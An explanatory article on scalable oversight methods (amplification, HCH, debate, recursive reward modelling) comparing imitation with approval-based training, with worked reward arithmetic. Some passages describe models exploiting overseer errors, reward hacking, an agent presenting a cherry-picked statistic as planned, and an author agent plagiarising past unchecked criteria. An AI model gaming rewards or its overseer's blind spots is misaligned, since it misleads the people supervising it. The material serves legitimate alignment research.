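# Training Models by Reward from an AI-Assisted Human Overseer: Amplification, Debate and Their Combinations

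## What is a human-and-model tree, and how can a model learn from one?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily do or check themselves. Amplification and debate are two of its earliest proposals. In amplification, a person supervises a model with the help of copies of that model. In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other and a judge decides which won. Both proposals date from the second half of the 2010s and remain research methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

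Training a model requires a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing that it can learn from. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sorts these signals by source. Sometimes a program can supply the signal, for example by computing the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. More often a person has to supply it, either by performing the task, as when someone labels photographs for a model to learn from, or by judging the model's performance. Some tasks are too large for a person to perform or judge, such as designing a city's transit system or managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

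People can judge some things they cannot do themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Few people could control the robot's joints well enough to produce one, but anybody can see whether it landed. Judging becomes difficult when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the judge to catch. Waiting to see how things turn out would be slow. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that someone learning to plan transit systems this way would wait ten years for each new data point. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that if people cannot compute the right answers themselves, it is unclear how they could teach a model to compute them or check afterwards that it does.

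Systematic mistakes by the judge are worse than random ones, which a model can average out by learning from many judgements. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, single out tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement goes wrong in consistent ways. Vague criteria alone do little harm. For example, people agree on whether a photograph shows a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for recognising one. But nineteenth-century physicists also broadly agreed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and a model that learned physics from their approval would have learned to defend that view.

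Much recent progress in AI came from training tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming exercises with automatic tests, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The paper contrasts these with a whole research project in quantitative social science. An AI agent doing such a project might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups, pick the most surprising one and write it up as if it had set out to study that question. Even an expert would have a hard time judging the finished project directly. Amplification and debate both respond by making the model help with its own supervision, which *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) calls the key idea.

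### The amplified overseer

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei use the example of asking what the largest risks would be in carrying out the design in a hundred-page document. Suppose the document is the plan for a new tram line, and a human overseer, H, has one afternoon to answer. H cannot read and check a hundred pages in that time, and the model, M, is at a stage of training where it gives a vague and unreliable answer if asked directly. So H breaks the question up. H asks one copy of M which assumptions the budget depends on, and one of them is that the tunnel runs through solid rock. H asks another copy what the ground survey found along the tunnel and learns that the survey covers only the northern half. H asks a third copy how far comparable tunnels overran their budgets when the ground was worse than expected. After a few more questions, H answers that the main risk is the unsurveyed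 ground under the southern half of the tunnel.

Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers let H answer the original. H working with copies of M is called the amplified overseer, or Amp(M). In general, H receives a question Q, asks a subquestion Q₁, gets the answer A₁ = M(Q₁), and continues for k rounds in total before writing a final answer A. H sees each answer before choosing the next question, so H can change direction, as H did when the tunnel came up. H never has to read most of the document, because each subquestion concerns a smaller part of it. If the copies split their subquestions in turn, the subquestions can shrink until each depends on a single fact.

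H mostly contributes judgement, such as deciding whether a two-year delay is worse than a large overspend, or whether poor service to one neighbourhood counts as a risk at all. There is no outside measure for these questions, so the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses the subquestions and combines their answers. Christiano and colleagues give this as the reason a human must take part. They hope M will learn these value judgements while it is learning to be competent.

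The scheme assumes that H and several copies of M can do better than one copy of M alone. Christiano and colleagues note that even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the result is still a usable training signal. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that can be done in parallel. They also have no office politics or competing careers, which are a large part of why teams of people are hard to run. Whether people can usefully break up hard, messy questions is a separate matter. Companies outperform individuals at many things, but this is at best suggestive evidence that they can.

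### Distillation, and where the tree comes from

Amp(M) answers better than M, but it is slow because every answer takes a person's time and many calls to the model. Distillation trains M to do quickly and alone what Amp(M) does or approves of. H can then work with copies of the improved M, which makes Amp(M) stronger, and distillation can start again.

At the start of training, the copies of M give random answers, so H effectively works alone and M learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then leave those questions to M and work on slightly harder ones, whose answers M also learns. OpenAI's example is network security. A person can judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and can also see that defending a network means considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. Training starts with log lines and works up until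 M can answer, in one step, the large question of how to defend the network.

Each round of distillation loses some ability, because M imitates Amp(M) imperfectly, and each round of amplification adds some. Harth says that progress requires the gain to exceed the loss every time. Improvement may also stop at any level of difficulty where the questions cannot be split into ones the current M can handle, or where H is not clever enough to see how to split them.

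If M learns by copying and copies well, then after several rounds it behaves like a tree of people. The model after the first round, M₁, behaves like H. The model after the second, M₂, copies H working with copies of M₁, so it behaves like H consulting several copies of H. M₃ copies H working with copies of M₂, so it behaves like H consulting people who each consult several more. If each person above the bottom level asks k subquestions, the model after n rounds, Mₙ, behaves like a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people. With ten subquestions each, M₄ behaves like a tree of 1,111 people.

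Nobody ever assembles these people. H works with one generation of models at a time, and the tree describes what the training aims at. M doesn't have to contain anything tree-shaped either, and Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to reach its answers by quite different routes from the ones H used. Harth adds that a big enough tree of people could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but no model that learns in this way could, because M has to answer fast. M can match the tree only on questions where a shorter way to the answer exists.

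The infinite version of the tree is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano defined it in the essay *Humans Consulting HCH* (January 2016, reposted in 2018). A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine to consult. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of Hugh, who is consulting another copy, without end. HCH gives useful answers only if the questions get smaller as they pass down the tree. As one reader pointed out under the essay, if Hugh passes each question along unchanged, no copy ever does any work.

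Another reader there asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had a day to think and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years, with no person thinking for more than a day at a time.

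### Copying answers and earning approval

M can learn from Amp(M) in two ways. In imitative amplification, M learns to reproduce the answers that Amp(M) writes. In approval-based amplification, M writes its own answer, Amp(M) rates it, and training pushes M towards answers that earn high ratings. The 2018 amplification experiments used imitation, though Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use a reward instead.

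Copying is a form of supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples of the right output. Training on approval instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only scores for its own outputs. The policy is the probability that the model produces each possible output for a given input, and the reward is the score an output receives. In each round of training, the policy produces some outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

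*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Google DeepMind in which the policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved mathematics problems. In the simplest version, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, voting for or against it each time. The reward was the share of votes in favour, so a solution that won six votes earned 0.75 whether or not it was correct. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key but kept it out of this reward, because they wanted to study the case where none exists. In approval-based amplification, H would score the solution with the help of copies of M, and the score would likewise not reflect any error that H and the copies overlooked.

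### Debate

Debate also trains by reward, which a model earns by winning an argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on holiday. One copy of the model, Alice, answers Alaska, and another, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a human judge would side with Bob at this point. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This continues until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and the judge names a winner. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by finding the weak point in the other's case. All the possible points and counterpoints, about beaches, temperatures, the time of year and so on, form a large tree, and the judge hears only the single path down it that the two opponents choose between them.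 If Alice gave up on Alaska halfway through and switched to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bob's answer had already beaten her first one. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

### Origins

Christiano developed the ideas behind amplification in a series of essays in the mid-2010s. The earliest, from 2014, described an agent that always takes the action its overseer would rate most highly. This required an overseer clever enough to be worth obeying, so Christiano proposed letting the overseer consult the agent. By 2018 Christiano was at OpenAI, and that year he and Dario Amodei co-wrote both of the OpenAI papers that set out amplification and debate. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification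 better. The two methods differ most in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of M with no stake in the original question answers each one, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater whose reward depends on defending its opening position.

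## How does training for an overseer's approval work, compared with imitating it?

Amp(M) can train M either by writing answers for M to copy or by scoring the answers that M writes. Let Y be the earlier question about the tram plan, "What is the largest risk in carrying it out?" To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the only possible answers are that (a) steel prices will rise, (b) nobody has surveyed the ground under the southern half of the tunnel, or (c) protests will delay the depot.

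H doesn't always ask the same subquestions. Usually H asks about steel prices early, finds something worrying and stops, so Amp(M) writes a with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2 H thinks to ask about the ground survey and Amp(M) writes b, and with probability 0.1 it writes c. When Amp(M) rates the three answers instead, it scores a at 0.6, b at 0.9 and c at 0.3. Now b scores highest, because once somebody has mentioned the ground, H can see that it matters more than steel prices.

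### Copying the answers

To train M by imitation, a developer puts many questions to Amp(M) and stores each one with its answer, as the pair (Y, Amp(M)(Y)). The training algorithm then adjusts M to make the stored answers more probable. Write q(X) for the probability that Amp(M) writes answer X, and p(X) for the probability that M does. The algorithm minimises the cross-entropy, which is this sum over all the answers:

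−Σ q(X) log p(X)

The cross-entropy heavily penalizes M for giving a low probability to something Amp(M) often writes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, splits the cross-entropy into a fixed part, which depends only on q, and a part that measures how far p is from q. Training can reduce only the second part, which is smallest when p equals q. In the example, if M starts by giving each answer a probability of one third, the cross-entropy is 1.10. Perfect training reduces it to 0.80, and M then answers a, b and c with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining 0.80 comes from the variation between H's afternoons, which M cannot predict.

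M's answers now have an average score of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63. The scores did not affect the training. M writes b a fifth of the time because Amp(M) does, and M would still do so whatever score Amp(M) gave b.

### Earning the ratings

In approval training M goes first. M samples an answer X according to its current probabilities, and Amp(M) gets a new question, "How good is answer X to Y?" Its reply is the score s(X). The simplest algorithm for learning from such scores is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. *Back to Basics* (2024) gives its update as the average, over answers that M itself samples, of

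s(X) × ∇ log p(X)

The second factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which to change M's internal numbers to make X more likely as fast as possible. The score sets the size of the step, so a high-scoring answer gets a bigger push upwards than a low-scoring one. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the answers with small pushes become less likely.

Suppose M keeps one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. *Small steps no more* (2025) works out the average REINFORCE update for this case. Each logit changes in proportion to

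p(X) × (s(X) − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score M currently earns. If M starts with one third on each answer, s̄ is 0.6, and the three logits change by 0, +0.1 and −0.1. The first step of imitation from the same starting point is q(X) − p(X) for each logit, or +0.37, −0.13 and −0.23. Imitation therefore begins by making b less likely, and approval training begins by making it more likely.

As b gains weight, M's average score rises above 0.6, so answer a falls below average and loses weight too. Only b stays above the average, and this continues until M always writes b and earns 0.9. *Small steps no more* proves that the algorithm ends up at the best-scoring option with probability one, for any fixed step size, so long as no two options have the same average score. Even with large steps, M keeps trying at least one alternative, because the push on an answer shrinks as its probability approaches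 one. This prevents M from getting locked into a bad answer that happened to do well early on. The proof covers a short list of options with a separate logit for each, whereas a language model uses shared parameters to choose among an astronomical number of answers, and M cannot learn that an answer is good until it happens to write it.

So far we have assumed that the scores are correct. Suppose instead that drilling records, which neither H nor the copies of M have seen, show solid rock along the whole tunnel. Answer b is then worth only 0.1, while the scores for a and c are still correct. The imitator's answers are worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.47 on average, and the approval-trained model's are worth 0.1. The overseer makes the same mistake in both cases, but it lowers the imitator's average by only a fifth as much, because Amp(M) writes b only a fifth of the time, whereas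 approval training has made M always write b, the one answer that Amp(M) misjudges. A later section covers how models find such mistakes and what can be done about it.

Developers can limit how far approval training moves a model from its starting point. Lambert describes the usual method, which subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength set by a number β. The best policy then multiplies each starting probability by e^(s(X)/β) and rescales. If training starts from the perfect imitator, the best policy gives b a probability of 0.85 when β = 0.1 and 0.26 when β = 1. Raising β therefore keeps the result closer to imitation, and lowering it brings the result closer to approval training without a penalty. Lambert adds that many developers who train models on checkable reasoning problems have turned the penalty off.

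### Why subtract a baseline

REINFORCE's updates point in the right direction on average, but an update from a single sample can point in the wrong direction. If M writes c, the worst answer, the update makes c more likely because its score of 0.3 is positive. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a typical score, from the score before multiplying. The table shows how the three logits change for each answer M might write, starting from a probability of one third for each answer, first with the raw scores and then with 0.6 subtracted.

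| Answer M writes | Score | Change to a, b, c with raw scores | Change to a, b, c with baseline 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | +0.4, −0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| b | 0.9 | −0.3, +0.6, −0.3 | −0.1, +0.2, −0.1 |
| c | 0.3 | −0.1, −0.1, +0.2 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0, +0.1, −0.1 | 0, +0.1, −0.1 |

The average update is the same with and without the baseline, but with the baseline, every step that changes the logits moves those of b and c in the right direction. The variance of the change to b's logit falls by a factor of 19.

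Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average push, because the probabilities of all the answers always add up to one, however M is adjusted. If every answer got the same score, the average push would therefore be zero, and subtracting a baseline is the same as giving every answer the same extra (negative) score. This works only if the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it is applied to. *Back to Basics* suggests using a running average of all the scores so far in training. Lambert describes another method, in which M writes several answers to each question and each answer's baseline is the average score of the others. If M wrote a, b and c once each, b's baseline would be the average of 0.6 and 0.3, and its adjusted score would be 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45.

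### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

H may struggle to choose between 0.6 and 0.7 for an answer about steel prices, and may give it 0.6 on Monday and 0.7 on Tuesday. When two answers are similar in quality, this variation can be larger than the difference between them. H will often find it easier to read both and pick the better one. Lambert reports that developers who train on human judgements mostly collect comparisons. Some let raters mark how strong their preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but they usually train only on which answer was preferred.

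The reward can come directly from a comparison instead of a score. M writes two answers, X and X′, and Amp(M) says which is better. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. If the two answers are the same, the reward is zero. In the example, where M still gives each answer probability one third, b beats a and c, and a beats c. The average rewards are 0 for a, +2/3 for b and −2/3 for c, so the logits change by 0, +0.22 and −0.22, in the same direction as before. The second answer serves as the baseline, so no separate one is needed. If Amp(M) gave the difference in scores, s(X) − s(X′), averaging over X′ would give exactly X's score minus M's average score.

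Recording only the winner leaves out how much better it was and whether either answer was good. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, and the preferred one is then only the less bad of the two.

Comparisons, unlike scores, can also form a cycle. H might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which leaves no top answer. Christiano suggests treating the comparisons as payoffs in a game between two copies of M, each trying to produce the winning answer. If training converges, it reaches an equilibrium of that game, which for this cycle means giving each answer a third of the time. More generally, an equilibrium contains no answer that some alternative reliably outperforms, which seems a reasonable goal when preferences are inconsistent.

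### One score for a whole answer

Reinforcement learning usually deals with long chains of decisions. A chess program that learns from the final result has to work out which of its forty moves mattered, which is called the credit assignment problem. Approval training looks much simpler. The questions come from a fixed list, and M's answer to one doesn't affect which comes next, so each episode is one question, one answer and one score. Lambert notes that researchers sometimes call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, where each pull of the lever pays out at once. *Back to Basics* argues for treating the whole answer as a single action, since the score arrives only once the answer is complete.

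M writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a list of finished answers. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. REINFORCE multiplies this sum by one score, so every token gets the same weight. Suppose M writes that the 2019 survey missed the southern half of the tunnel, when the survey was in 2021. If the answer earns 0.9, training makes the wrong year more likely along with the good point. Training will separate the error from the good point only if M also writes versions with the right year and Amp(M) scores them higher, which requires Amp(M) to notice the error.

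In a 2019 discussion with Christiano, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why anyone would use reinforcement learning for a one-step problem. Christiano answered that the model still outputs its words one at a time, so the algorithm needs REINFORCE and a baseline, and that the problem could equally well be called a contextual bandit. Shah then restated it as a long problem with rare rewards. At each step, the state is the question plus the unfinished answer, and the possible actions are the words M could add. Only the action that ends the answer earns a reward, which is the overseer's score.

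In that form the baseline can change from word to word. Some algorithms train an extra copy of the model, called a value function, to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. In Lambert's illustration, an answer scores 0.73, and the value function's prediction rises from 0.45 near the start to 0.73 at the end. The early words get credit for the 0.28 difference between the score and the prediction, and the last words get none because the prediction already matched the score. For the tram answer, this could give most of the credit to the words that first mention the ground.

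When M learns by imitation, its mistakes can compound. M learns which word comes next in texts that Amp(M) wrote, but when working alone it has to continue its own text. One odd word can leave M with a text unlike its training examples, which makes another mistake more likely. Lambert discusses older results on imitation learning in which the expected loss can grow with the square of the sequence length, but cautions that they are an analogy for language models rather than a guarantee. Approval training avoids this problem because M practises on its own answers throughout.

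Imitation can avoid it too. In on-policy distillation, as Lambert describes it, the student model writes the answer, and a teacher model then gives the probability that it would have written each word. The student's reward for a word is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. This is reinforcement learning on the student's own samples, but the aim is still to match the teacher. Applying it to Amp(M) would take some extra step, because a person working with several copies of M doesn't provide a probability for every word.

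### What counts as imitation?

William Saunders, writing as William_S (2019), argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the two methods converge to the same answer, the one Amp(M) rates highest, given perfect distillation and unlimited computation. In the update he called imitation, M proposes an answer, the system samples many others, Amp(M) rates each one, and training makes M more likely to give the highest-rated answer. The other update is REINFORCE, with Amp(M)'s ratings as scores. In the example, both would end at b.

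Wei Dai, another regular writer on AI safety, objected in a comment on the essay that this misses the purpose of imitation. If Amp(M) searches only a few answers, perhaps because H thinks a wide search is dangerous, a faithful copy should do the same, even if it misses the answer Amp(M) would have rated highest. Shah agreed that both of Saunders's schemes looked like approval training. If one replaces "How good is answer X to Y?" with an ordinary reward, the scheme Saunders called imitation becomes a familiar kind of reinforcement learning that combines random search with gradient steps. Shah's own version of imitation runs Amp(M) on many questions, stores the answers and trains M on the question-answer pairs.

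Saunders replied that he meant a human who could do anything while answering, including search through every possible answer for the one with the best rating. Imitating that human leads to the top-rated answer. In the example, H would list a, b and c, have the copies of M help rate each one, and write down b every time. The probabilities to copy would then be 0, 1 and 0, so imitation and approval training would agree. A developer could tell H to search only a little, but Saunders thought this might be hard to do without making the system less capable, and nobody had worked out what a safe limited search would look like.

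Shah's definition is more useful because it distinguishes what Amp(M) writes from what Amp(M) would approve of, which can differ. Saunders's claim is true in the special case where the overseer always writes whatever it would rate highest. He is still right to warn that choosing imitation doesn't by itself rule out a search for approval, since the search may be part of what M imitates.

Using reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish approval training from imitation, as on-policy distillation shows. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) mentions an approval signal that might lead back to imitation. The overseer H decides on an answer before seeing the model M's answer, then scores M's answer by how close it comes, so nothing M writes can change H's mind about the right answer. In ordinary approval training, M's answer can change H's mind, so M can get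 credit for a good idea that H would never have had, or for a bad idea that H finds convincing.

### Using both for different questions

Saunders began with a puzzle about Atari games. Suppose imitative amplification produces a system that can judge how good a move is in any situation, and reinforcement learning then trains a player to choose the moves that system rates highest. The improvement seems to stop there, because choosing good moves doesn't obviously help the system judge them. Without better judgements, the scheme is just ordinary reinforcement learning.

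Saunders's answer was that judging a move involves smaller questions, and that some of these are themselves searches that a reward can improve. M could learn to answer "What is a good action to take from this state?" by reward, with the judgement of the action as the score. It could learn to judge actions by imitating an overseer who asks what would be most useful to know about the action's consequences. It could then learn to answer that last question by reward, scored by how useful the information turned out to be. In a game where the player dodges falling rocks, for example, a useful fact might be that moving left leads into a dead end. As M gets better at finding such facts, the overseer's judgement of moves improves, and so does the reward for choosing them.

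Saunders suggested that the system could learn to answer any question from the overseer's demonstrations, the overseer's ratings or both. He expected imitation to be faster when people's demonstrations are already good, because the model doesn't have to find the right answer by trial and error. He expected reward to be faster when the demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce exactly. A system that also learns by reward might learn to break questions down better than the people who showed it how. But it might also end up thinking very differently from them, and Saunders wanted to be careful about how far to let that go.

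### Recursive reward modelling

Plain approval training needs Amp(M) to rate a great many answers, and H takes part in every rating. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) proposes a closely related scheme that uses less of H's time. It starts from reward modelling, in which a user gives feedback on some of an agent's behaviour and a separate reward model learns to predict that feedback. The agent then trains against the reward model. If the feedback consists of comparisons, the usual reward model assigns each answer X a number r(X) so that the chance of the user preferring X to X′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(X) − r(X′))). An agent can need weeks of playing time to learn a single Atari game, so nobody could rate every move, but feedback on a small part of the play is enough if the reward model generalises well from it.

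Reward modelling fails when the user can't tell good results from bad ones. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate harder ones. The user trains agent A₁ by reward modelling without any help. A₁ then helps the user evaluate what A₂ does as the user trains it on a harder task, and each later agent Aₖ is trained with help from Aₖ₋₁ in the same way.

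Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would be too slow, so an assistant could summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and comment on how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The user trains the assistant on these jobs by reward modelling too. The copies of M in the tram example learned by imitation to answer subquestions as the earlier overseer would have, whereas this assistant learns to answer in whatever way earns a high reward.

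The user has to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel is original, the author agent may copy an existing one or do anything else the checks would miss. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose a list of things to check and another to point out what is missing from it. They leave open whether an assistant's errors grow from one round to the next or whether the process can correct them.

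The scheme also needs judging a task's outcome to be easier than doing the task, at every level. Leike and colleagues admit that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since the user has to work out the answer to judge a bare "yes". It may hold if the agent also has to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

Christiano treats amplification as a general framework covering any method that alternates between amplifying an agent and distilling the result. He counts recursive reward modelling as one such method, although DeepMind's researchers seem to have arrived at it mostly on their own. Leike and colleagues also describe it as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. In Hubinger's notation, the user who trains M₂ is Amp(M₁), as in the other versions.

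Recursive reward modelling most closely resembles approval-based amplification, and the two differ mainly in the time span the reward covers. In approval-based amplification, Amp(M) scores a single answer, and M's reward does not depend on what happens later. In recursive reward modelling, the agent may act over many steps, such as running a series of experiments and writing them up, and the user need only judge the outcome. Leike and colleagues see this as an advantage. If the user rated each step, they would have to work out which steps lead to a good result. An agent trained on outcomes has to work this out for itself, and may find a route the user would not have thought of. Hubinger agrees that this could let the agent learn long-term strategies that approval of single steps would never reward, but adds that it could also make the agent more dangerous.

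## Why not simply imitate the overseer?

A model that copied its overseer perfectly would never do anything the overseer wouldn't do. Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, calls such a system a copycat and considers this its main safety advantage. A copycat won't plot to take over the world unless its user would, and it takes no complicated argument to see why. It could also do more than people can do alone, because, as Christiano points out in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another Arbital essay, the people who give the demonstrations can use AI systems themselves, as H does in Amp(M).

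Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this promise even for very advanced models. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A model that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor copy of a person, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one. They also reject several arguments that part of the model might pursue its own ends. One is that accurate prediction may require a subroutine that chooses what to think about next, and that this subroutine might try to seize more resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest model it could learn of their effects would cover only that computation.

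This defence relies on the copy being close. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes an imperfect copy of a person who plans only a limited time ahead. The model learns the planning but not the limit. Christiano's objection also concerns imperfect copies, but it applies to harmless tasks too.

### The robot that topples the blocks

Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks by demonstration. In 95 per cent of trials the person stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can topple the pile in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by toppling the pile every time.

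Suppose the robot topples the pile with probability t and stacks slowly with probability 1 − t. The robot and the person do the same thing only when both topple the pile, which happens with probability 0.05 × t. This probability is highest, at 0.05, when the robot always topples the pile.

Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Write r(x) for the probability that the robot does x and h(x) for the probability that the person does. KL(robot, human) averages over what the robot does:

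Σ r(x) ln(r(x) / h(x))

If the robot always topples, the sum has a single term, ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If it ever stacks slowly, even once in a million trials, the sum includes an action with h(x) = 0, and the divergence is infinite.

An observer could also watch one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and guess whose it was. The table compares three robots on these measures.

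| What the robot does | Chance of matching the person | KL(robot, human) | How often the observer guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always topples | 0.05 | 3.0 | 97.5% |
| Topples 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.0025 | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The observer's guesses don't rank either of the top two robots above the other. If the observer instead gives a probability and loses more for being confidently wrong, as is usual when training a model for this job, always toppling becomes the hardest behaviour to detect.

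The order of the two distributions matters. KL(human, robot) averages over what the person does, so each term is h(x) ln(h(x) / r(x)). The person stacks quickly 95 per cent of the time and the robot never does, so this divergence is infinite whatever the robot chooses and can't be used to rank its options. Ordinary imitation training reduces this same divergence, which is the part of its cross-entropy loss that depends on the model.

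Now suppose the robot can manage a quick stack once in a thousand trials. The cross-entropy is then finite, at 0.95 × ln 1000 + 0.05 × ln(1/t), where t is the probability that the robot topples the stack. Slow stacking does not reduce the cross-entropy, because the person never does it, so the robot minimises the cross-entropy by toppling the stack in all the other trials. This gives 6.56, compared with 6.71 if it topples the stack 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly.

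The developer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that developers have no guarantee that a real imitator will do only what its user would do, and shouldn't want such a guarantee. Approval training avoids the problem because the robot learns from the person's scores. If a person scores a slow stack at 0.9 and a collapse at 0, the robot learns to stack slowly.

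The person could demonstrate by operating the robot remotely, which would remove differences between a human arm and a mechanical one. But the robot may still be unable to learn what its operator does, perhaps because it has too little training data or its model is too small.

### An overseer that outgrows the model

In amplification, the target that the model imitates improves every round. A large enough model might one day copy an unaided person almost perfectly, but if each person asks ten subquestions, the fourth model has to match a tree of 1,111 people and the fifth a tree of 11,111. The model stays the same size unless the developer enlarges it, so Amp(M) eventually writes answers that M cannot reproduce. Christiano said in an online discussion that this case was the main motivation for *Against mimicry*.

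Suppose somebody asks how far a tram tunnel will overrun its budget. Amp(M) uses several hundred copies of M to work through the cost tables and answers "312 million". M can't do that calculation in one step, but it can estimate "probably between 200 and 400 million". Amp(M) never gives a range because it has done the calculation, so imitation doesn't reward M for a range and trains it to write a precise figure, which will usually be wrong. An overseer who scored M's answers could instead give the range 0.7 and a wrong figure 0.1, and M would learn to write the range.

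Because M writes word by word, imitating Amp(M) requires it to continue half-finished answers as a more capable writer would, which may be harder than writing a decent answer of its own. Christiano considers the key problem with mimicry to be that learning to imitate is often harder than achieving the same goal by other means.

In *How common is imitation?*, also on Arbital, Christiano predicts that imitation methods will not become dangerous as developers scale them up. They may instead stop working, and developers will then replace them or add something to them. If developers add a reward, imitation will have given only temporary protection.

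### Judging instead of producing

Approval training can reward good ideas that H would never have had, so Hubinger expects it to produce more capable models than imitation if people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them.

Wei Dai gave Christiano the example of an overseer who wants to know whether a code can be broken. Training M by imitation would seem to require an overseer who is an expert at attacking codes, whereas training by approval only requires one who can recognise a successful attack, which is much easier. Christiano disagreed that imitation requires this expertise. H could ask two copies of M to solve the problem, generate a third solution at random, have the copies evaluate all three and keep the best. Repeated over many rounds, this does what reinforcement learning does, with roughly the same amount of computation and the same dangers. Imitation can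 therefore go beyond what H knows, but only through the kind of search that Saunders warned about.

It is less clear whether approval training is faster. Hubinger suggests that human judgement may be a richer training signal than an automatic measure of how far M's answer is from Amp(M)'s, but also notes that a powerful language model could compute this distance, which might make that signal rich too. A demonstration also supplies every word of a good answer, while a score is only one number.

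Judging loses its advantage when the judge can't understand the proposal. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A supervisor who doesn't know what these are can't tell whether the plan is any good. With amplification, copies of M could explain the idea piece by piece, but the essay expresses doubt that this would work well. Hubinger raises the related problem of an idea that sounds compelling but turns out to be useless. Developers will notice if this becomes clear quickly, but if it takes years, as it might with a transit plan, approval training will look better than it is.

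An imitator also copies H's poor habits in splitting up questions, such as stopping at steel prices. Saunders suggested that a reward could teach M to do better, and later added that it was unclear how imitation could improve on H's decompositions without a search for ones that win approval. But if M's sub-questions were unfamiliar, H would find it harder to check whether they covered everything that mattered.

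Experiments with people are easier to run with approval than with imitation, because approval needs smaller trees. Suppose each person may read one page of the hundred-page tram plan. Writing an answer from scratch takes a hundred readers, but choosing between two finished answers that each rely on three pages takes only six, who report whether those pages support the claims. However, these six readers won't notice a risk that both answers left out. These experiments also don't show whether models trained on such trees do well. The best early evidence on that comes from models trained to summarise.

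### Why Christiano and Ought changed course

Christiano and Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments in which people solved problems by splitting them up, both moved from imitation towards approval. Dai's summary of their reasons, in a comment on an essay by Hubinger, is one participant's account and draws mostly on emails between Dai, Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders.

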